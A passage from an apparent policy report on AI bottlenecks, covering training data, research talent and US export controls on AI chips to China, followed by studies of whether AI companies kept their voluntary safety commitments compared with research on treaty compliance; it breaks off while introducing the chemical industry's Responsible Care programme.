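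Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of good human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by having models write training material for other models. They also build training environments, which are simulated tasks with answers that software can check, such as repairing a broken program. Both methods use a lot of computing power, so the shortage of text adds to demand for chips.

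Developers also pay people to write examples and grade models' answers. Sastry and colleagues put this market at about $5 billion in 2023. Its suppliers look replaceable. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, in June 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with the company and Google reportedly planned to do the same.

Narrow datasets may be a better place to intervene. For example, few laboratories hold detailed measurements of dangerous viruses. Keeping this data private might, until it leaked, make it harder to train a model that could help design such a virus, without slowing AI in general.

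### Talent is scarce but nobody owns it

Talent can matter as much as chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and computing power as others already had. But researchers, unlike chips, can leave to work for a rival.

The best-known figures on where top AI researchers work come from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47% of top researchers had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China. These figures are old, and they cover only people who publish, which leaves out much of the work at frontier developers. More recently, researchers at the Hoover Institution found that over half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had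 studied and worked only in China.

America's strength in AI depends heavily on immigrants, and turning them away may send them to its rivals. Export controls can keep chips from a rival if they work, but a researcher who is refused a visa can work somewhere else. The American government nevertheless introduced a $100,000 fee in September 2025 for new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreigners. China has reportedly tried to keep its experts by telling some of them not to travel to the United States.

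The pay on offer suggests that top AI researchers are scarce. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to recruit them to Meta with very large pay packages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg also promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", presumably because good researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. If so, a company or country with plenty of chips will find it easier to attract talent, and one that loses access to chips may also lose researchers.

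If AI systems come to do much of the research, developers will need more chips and fewer people with scarce skills, so those staff will lose some of their leverage.

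## Export controls as a test of a bottleneck

The American controls on selling AI chips to China are the largest attempt so far to use an AI bottleneck against a rival. The US government has been trying for four years to refuse these sales to China, a large and determined buyer.

### From the first rule to the defence bill

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips, and BIS would usually refuse it. Japan and the Netherlands put export controls on their own toolmakers in 2023.

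The first rule covered only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS restricted fast chips regardless of their links, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

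| Chip | Compared with the H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | Same speed, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15% of the speed, faster memory | Blocked in April 2025, licensed from that summer |
| H200 | Same speed, more and faster memory | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | More than twice the speed | Not allowed |

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then let them resume in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the H200. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that the deal capped sales to China at half the number of chips sold in the United States and gave the government up to 25% of the revenue. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not reduce production capacity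 for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but the records described in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) still listed the orders as "not shipped". Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

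Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover rented computing power. BIS addressed this in November 2026, and claimed that the old rule had already covered renting. Exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. The same article notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their owner starts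 renting them to Chinese customers.

Congress may soon go further. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that three bills had received the last approval they needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It would also let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales.
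- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The Match Act** would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools further. A late change lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

Congress had not passed the defence bill at the time of that report, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Accounts of the Overwatch Act also differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in the revised text as permanent.

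### How much computing power China lost

Nvidia said in November 2023 that 20–25% of its data-centre revenue had been coming from China and the other destinations that now needed licences. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time, to just over 8% at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If the earlier revenue share is the baseline, the controls reduced China's share by about 12 to 17 percentage points.

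That is probably too high. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first rule, and American companies then bought chips on a scale that Chinese companies might not have matched even without the controls. Sales revenue also isn't the same as a share of the world's computing power.

The unused H200 licences give another way to estimate what the controls withhold. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so delivering the approved chips would have increased China's stock by over 40%. Sellers had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. That is more than China's entire stock, although some buyers may have asked both Nvidia and AMD to fill the same order.

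IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The figure within that range depends on the kind of arithmetic used to rate Blackwell chips. This scenario requires controls to work perfectly, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit on the gap.

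None of these figures include rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from American cloud providers. Even the lower figure is about a third of what China has at home, and the higher one would make the ownership figures nearly irrelevant to what Chinese developers can do. The new rule on renting may therefore matter more than another restriction on sales.

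### Smuggling and Huawei

In testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling before October 2023, when the H800 was still legal. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Journalists at *The Information* interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When smugglers heard that an inspector was coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines.

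CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Smuggling on this scale shows that the export controls are leaky. It also shows that buyers found the legal chips a poor substitute, since they would have had little reason to buy smuggled chips if those they could get legally from Nvidia or Huawei were as good.

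According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened versions, reached China legally. Huawei's output has since grown quickly. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

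Huawei can sell more chips every year and take more of the Chinese market while China falls further behind in computing power, because Nvidia's output is growing too and its chips are improving faster. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output of computing power, already under 4% of Nvidia's, could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

### The lag in models

The controls have had a smaller visible effect on the models themselves. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. It combined many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each American advance. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. That figure includes American models such as Meta's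 Llama. Both estimates are about a year old, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained with those tests in mind.

Seven months is surprisingly short. Leading developers have recently increased the computing power used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a two- or threefold difference, far less than the difference in the computing power the two countries own. Chinese developers may be making up the rest by concentrating their chips on a few projects, renting abroad and using methods others have published. American officials also accuse them of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one.

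Chinese developers might have caught up without the controls, so a steady lag does not show that the controls have failed either. The race to build chatbots had barely begun when the controls took effect, so there is no useful earlier record for comparison.

DeepSeek's R1 provides little evidence about the later controls, though critics often cite it as proof that the controls don't work. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it reported training on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. This is evidence of skilled engineering and of a badly drafted first rule.

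DeepSeek's own statements suggest that chips are a real constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025 its technical report on V3.2 said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computing power. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said his team had little computing power to spare because serving customers used most of it.

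These people have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses a weak model and makes a good one look more impressive. Their behaviour is more convincing than their statements. When Washington began to discuss new restrictions in November 2026, Chinese companies tried to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules changed, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

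### Delay and substitution

Supporters say the controls gave the United States more time. After a classified briefing, two Republican committee chairmen said the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the evidence, and both men wanted tighter controls.

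Opponents say the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. The Townhall column compares them to a law the columnist voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The satellite controls created the competition, as Emerson's account of dependence would predict.

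Satellite export controls may be a poor guide to how chip controls will work. European companies could already build most of a satellite, whereas Huawei can't buy ASML's most advanced machines or as much high-bandwidth memory as it needs. The chip controls cover the tools China would need to make substitutes, as well as the chips themselves. They will probably work for longer than the satellite controls did, but once China has its own tools, the United States will have permanently lost that leverage.

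The two sides also disagree about what limits Huawei. If it lacks customers, selling Nvidia chips to China would take business from Huawei and slow its progress. If it lacks factories and memory, it will still sell everything it can make, and Nvidia's chips would add to China's total. IFP holds the second view, and also expects the Chinese government to keep demand for Chinese chips high through procurement rules, regardless of US policy. The evidence favours IFP for now, since Epoch AI also finds that memory limits Huawei, but this could change if Chinese companies learn to make enough memory themselves.

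Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC by 2020. Some of the domestic substitution that critics blame on the 2022 rules, and some of the American lead that supporters credit to them, would therefore have come about anyway.

### China's rare-earth controls

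China has its own bottleneck in rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for cars, missiles and some of the machines that make chips. According to the International Energy Agency, China refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes about 94% of the strongest magnets. Rare earths pass the four tests about as well as advanced chips do.

In April 2025, during a trade war over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for several days. When the United States let H20 chip sales to China resume in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets. His statement is fairly direct evidence that China used its bottleneck to get American chip controls relaxed, although officials have reasons to present a concession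 as a trade.

China went further on 9 October 2025, announcing controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. It also said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping, and both sides backed down. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

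The episode is a problem for any strategy that assumes the United States can restrict chips without retaliation. A country that exploits one bottleneck has to expect the other side to exploit its own, so which chips Washington can withhold depends partly on how many magnets it has in stock. China's leverage can also erode. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. But new mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and a car plant can run out of magnets in weeks.

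### Who decides whether to use the lever

America's export policy changed a great deal between late 2025 and late 2026, although its position in the chip supply chain changed little. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Within weeks, the administration agreed to H200 sales to China. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

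Nvidia also had a part in drafting the conditions for those sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and the lawyer passed their comments to officials. It is unclear whether the department changed anything in response. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but here the comments also came from buyers that the conditions were meant to restrain.

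Enforcement also depends on officials' willingness to act. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). The department was also slow to act on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

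Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to a *New York Times* account summarised by Lau and colleagues. The case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the same newspaper reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send them. Huang later testified that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

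The allegations came just before elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, and leaders of both parties called for tighter rules. Many lawmakers had already wanted them. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee had backed an earlier version of the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The Senate's draft of the defence bill already contained all three measures when the scandal broke, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The scandal seems mainly to have made it embarrassing to block the bills.

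The United States has consistently tried to deny China the best chips, the Blackwell line, so a realist could describe these as quarrels about timing. But the H200 licences covered enough chips to increase China's computing power by over 40%, and the decision to grant them depended on one president's view of trade and one company's access to him. Putting the controls into law would make such reversals harder. Anyone planning a strategy around chips should still expect the supplier to lobby against using the bottleneck, because it loses a sale with every refusal.

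### Slower, but safer?

Slowing Chinese developers is a different aim from making AI safer. The usual argument linking the two comes from the AGI realists, who say that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. But the developers at the front of the race are American companies, often within a few months of each other, and the controls don't slow any of them, so a cautious OpenAI would still have to worry about Google and Anthropic.

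The controls may even speed up the leading AI developers. TSMC and the memory makers can sell everything they produce, so most chips that don't go to China probably go to someone else. IFP argues for controls partly for this reason, since exports to China could leave fewer chips for American customers. That makes sense as industrial policy, but for someone worried about how fast AI is advancing, it means the controls shift computing power between developers and do little to reduce the total.

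Export controls could also make the race more hostile. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, if the controls increased America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety (lead divided by enmity) would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the example shows only that a larger lead isn't automatically safer.

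A shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company that can't serve many customers itself can still win users abroad by letting them run the model on their own machines. Commercial strategy and a belief in open research may explain these releases equally well. But if the shortage plays a part, the controls reduce safety in one way, because nobody can recall a published model or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards.

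On the other side, the controls probably do limit how many copies of a powerful model China's armed forces or security services can run, and slow any Chinese developer trying to reach a dangerous capability first. This helps if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones or if defenders use the delay, but the controls don't ensure either.

The most lasting safety benefit of export controls may come from tracking chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Then, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its processors are. If such tools work, and smugglers can't fool them as they fooled inspectors with copied serial numbers, governments could later use them to check compliance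 with an agreement to limit training. China would have to accept the same checks on its own chips, and may be reluctant if it knows the technology mainly as a way to stop it from getting chips.

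## Studies of whether commitments are kept

Almost none of the promises AI companies have made provide for inspectors, so researchers checking whether a company kept its word have to rely mainly on what the company publishes. Several groups have checked pledges from 2023 and 2024 this way. Political scientists and economists have larger samples, from treaties, the chemical industry and corporate climate targets, and some have tried to estimate what would have happened without the promise.

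### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

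The White House commitments did not say what would count as keeping them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They then scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, making 480 decisions in total. Two researchers made each decision independently, citing a source and a quotation, and they agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the decisions on which they disagreed.

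One indicator covers the promise to empower trust and safety teams. A company got the point if its documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they described pre-launch safety assessments and teams with the power to block malicious users. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineering team but got a zero because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

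OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The mean was 52%, though other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's detailed tables give Palantir full marks on this commitment instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.)

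Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find adequate public evidence, whatever the reason, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected. They defend this rule on the grounds that the promises were public and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also gives each company control over its own score, since the company decides what to publish.

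But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A careful company also has good reason not to describe its security to potential thieves. The researchers accept this, but point out that each security measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers accepted what companies said about themselves and ignored leaks and press reports. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On labelling AI-generated content, eight companies got full marks because they made no models that produce audio or images. The share of promises companies kept could therefore be higher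 or lower than the overall mean, which is roughly the share for which a diligent outsider could find supporting evidence.

The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the mean. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. This is what Downs and colleagues would expect, since companies most reliably did what they already had commercial reasons to do.

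### Why some signatories score higher

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safe development of frontier AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The later group had only two months less to act and publish, so the shorter time probably doesn't explain its lower average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

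These two findings are nearly the same, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed later, so signing early does not seem to have had much effect by itself.

Forum membership might help a company keep its promises, since the Forum publishes technical guidance on doing so. It also raises scores more directly, as two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and members got both points largely because they belonged to the Forum. According to the paper's table of individual scores, these two indicators account for about 5 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

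Much of the remaining gap probably reflects which companies join. The members are large AI developers, and the first version of the commitments used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to define which future models it covered. Several of the later signatories mostly use or support other companies' models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. A company with few frontier models also has less to disclose and fewer staff to write the disclosures.

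The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they did differently because of it. Such reports would be self-serving, but they would at least contain a specific claim that staff and outsiders could dispute.

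### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

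Checking whether a company published a document by a certain date is much easier than checking whether it protects children. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and it gave six companies an F. No company scored above Anthropic's B−, partly because even the published frameworks had vague thresholds.

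METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, applies a looser standard in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It checks only whether a company has published a framework for severe risks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of document, and the other six, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing that counted.

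Some of the 12 would have had a framework without the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit (perhaps with the summit in mind). But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Six companies following their own schedules would be unlikely to all publish just before the deadline, so the pledge probably changed when they published, and may have changed whether some of them published at all.

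This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, but a company can have a framework that commits it to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, part of the weakness is a choice, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

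Under many of the frameworks, a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so nobody can show that the company broke its commitment. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so all the companies could lower their standards together without breaking their commitments.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow the frameworks they have written. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to hire outsiders to check. Without such reviews, the Seoul trackers can measure whether companies wrote down their plans, which is the easiest part of the pledge to keep, but often not whether companies follow them.

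### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

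Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company got above a D+ in that category. Two years after the Seoul summit, Z.ai still had no published safety framework, and the index's recommendations for Mistral still included publishing a full one.

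These grades measure companies against what the experts consider adequate. A company could keep every promise and still fail, or earn credit for something it never promised. The index is therefore a poor measure of compliance, but a company can't improve its grade by promising less.

Companies may weaken their commitments instead of keeping them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. A company that rewrites a pledge before it has to act on it has not strictly broken the pledge, and a researcher who compared its conduct with the current text would find that it had complied. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without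 clear justification, and recommend that companies explain each change.

Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one. Some of this change may come from the indicators the new edition added for major safety incidents and military use. The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for restrictions on AI. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. It may be reasonable to mark a company down for secrecy, but it is odd to do so for disagreeing with a petition. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they probably don't affect the overall ranking much.

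### Easy treaties and effective ones

A sample of 16 or 20 companies is too small to separate the effect of a promise from the character of the companies that made it. There is more data on treaties, and scholars have debated how to interpret it for longer. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually comply with their treaties. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply, so clarification and help work better than punishment.

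Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared treaties to orchestras that play easy music in reply to this school. They also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state that has given up more can gain more by cheating. In the repeated game described earlier, a player earned 10 in a round by breaking a promise and 6 by keeping it, and restraint lasted only if the discount factor was at least 0.5. If the promise required so little that breaking it earned only 6.5, a discount factor of 0.11 would be enough.

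The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, is a good example of a promise that was easy to keep. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and both superpowers largely respected the limits, so an inspector who counted only launchers would have reported a success. But over the next decade each side added thousands of warheads, mainly by putting several on a single missile.

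Both sides of this debate could find support in the White House scores. Some of the commitments were so vague that the researchers scoring them often disagreed, and the Chayeses could blame that vagueness for poor compliance. The companies also did best on the indicators that were least burdensome for them, as Downs and colleagues would predict. A clearer text should help a lot if vagueness is the main problem. But if the main problem is the burden of complying, a clearer text will make breaches easier to see, and companies may respond by refusing to sign it.

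*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 with higher-quality designs. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that appeared likely to make treaties in these weaker areas more effective. Transparency and oversight arrangements did not appear likely to do so.

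This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publicity alone will hold AI companies to their word. But the finding about enforcement also has a selection problem. States may agree to penalties only when they already expect to comply, in which case the penalties would not explain their compliance. An average over many treaties also hides exceptions. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is widely considered a success. It helped that substitutes were available, and the treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join.

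Hoffman and co-authors also found that the treaties that worked seemed to do so more through socialisation and changing norms than through slow legal processes. This partly supports constructivism, but constructivists still have to explain why human rights treaties, where norms should matter most, did so poorly.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The dispute between Simmons and von Stein concerns one rule in the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade and services, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons studied more than a hundred countries over about three decades and found that states bound by Article VIII were much less likely to restrict such payments. The Fund rarely punished violators, so she attributed compliance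 to the value of a reputation for keeping legal promises.

Von Stein suspected that the states that accepted the article were the ones that already intended to keep their markets open. The Fund had encouraged this because it wanted governments to remove their restrictions before accepting.

She addressed this with a statistical model that analyzes signing and compliance together and allows unmeasured causes, such as a finance minister's belief in free trade, to affect both. Most of the treaty's apparent effect then disappeared. The states that signed did comply, but mainly for the same reasons that had led them to sign.

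Simmons and Hopkins objected that this result depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed, which the data can't confirm. They instead paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured economic and political traits, and found that signing still made a difference. But this matching can't account for differences in what governments want.

Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, tried to get around this by looking at governments whose preferences had changed after signing. They used shifts in the governing party's politics as a sign that a state might now want more restrictions than it had when it accepted the article. The commitment still seemed to hold these governments back. If treaties only identified states that were already willing to comply, the effect should have disappeared once their preferences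 changed.

This is probably the best evidence that Article VIII constrained anyone, although party politics is a rough guide to what a government wants. It also suggests a test for AI companies. A safety framework that stays in force after a less cautious chief executive takes over is more likely to be constraining the company than one that has only applied to the people who wrote it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

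Monetary policy is very different from AI, and realists expect promises to be weakest where security is at stake. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a harder test of whether states keep their commitments. Almost every state has joined, and those without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The agency's board has reported six states to the Security Council for breaking their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. About 97% of members have not been reported, but most of them had neither the means nor the desire to build a bomb, so the figure is weak evidence of what the treaty changed.

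*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) addressed the selection problem by using each state's record of joining other agreements to estimate how willing it was to take on commitments of this kind. It then compared members of the NPT with non-members that seemed about equally willing. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This supports the institutionalists on arms control, where their view has been challenged most often.

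The estimate depends on the assumption that joining other treaties reveals a state's attitude to nuclear weapons. A government might sign many agreements to look respectable while intending to break one of them. Iraq secretly pursued a bomb in the 1980s while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Realists can also explain any effect that remains. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme, and it depended on American troops for its defence. Its ratification reflected a decision that the United States had helped to force. The treaty may still have been useful to the United States, because it gave inspectors a right of access and made later cheating easier to condemn. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is therefore encouraging evidence about promises backed by inspectors and a great power, but weaker evidence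 about promises with neither.

### The chemical industry's self-regulation

Companies differ from states, so studies of industry may be a better guide to AI. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme in which members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with their neighbours. In the early years, members assessed their own progress without outside auditors, and the association did not publish each company's results.

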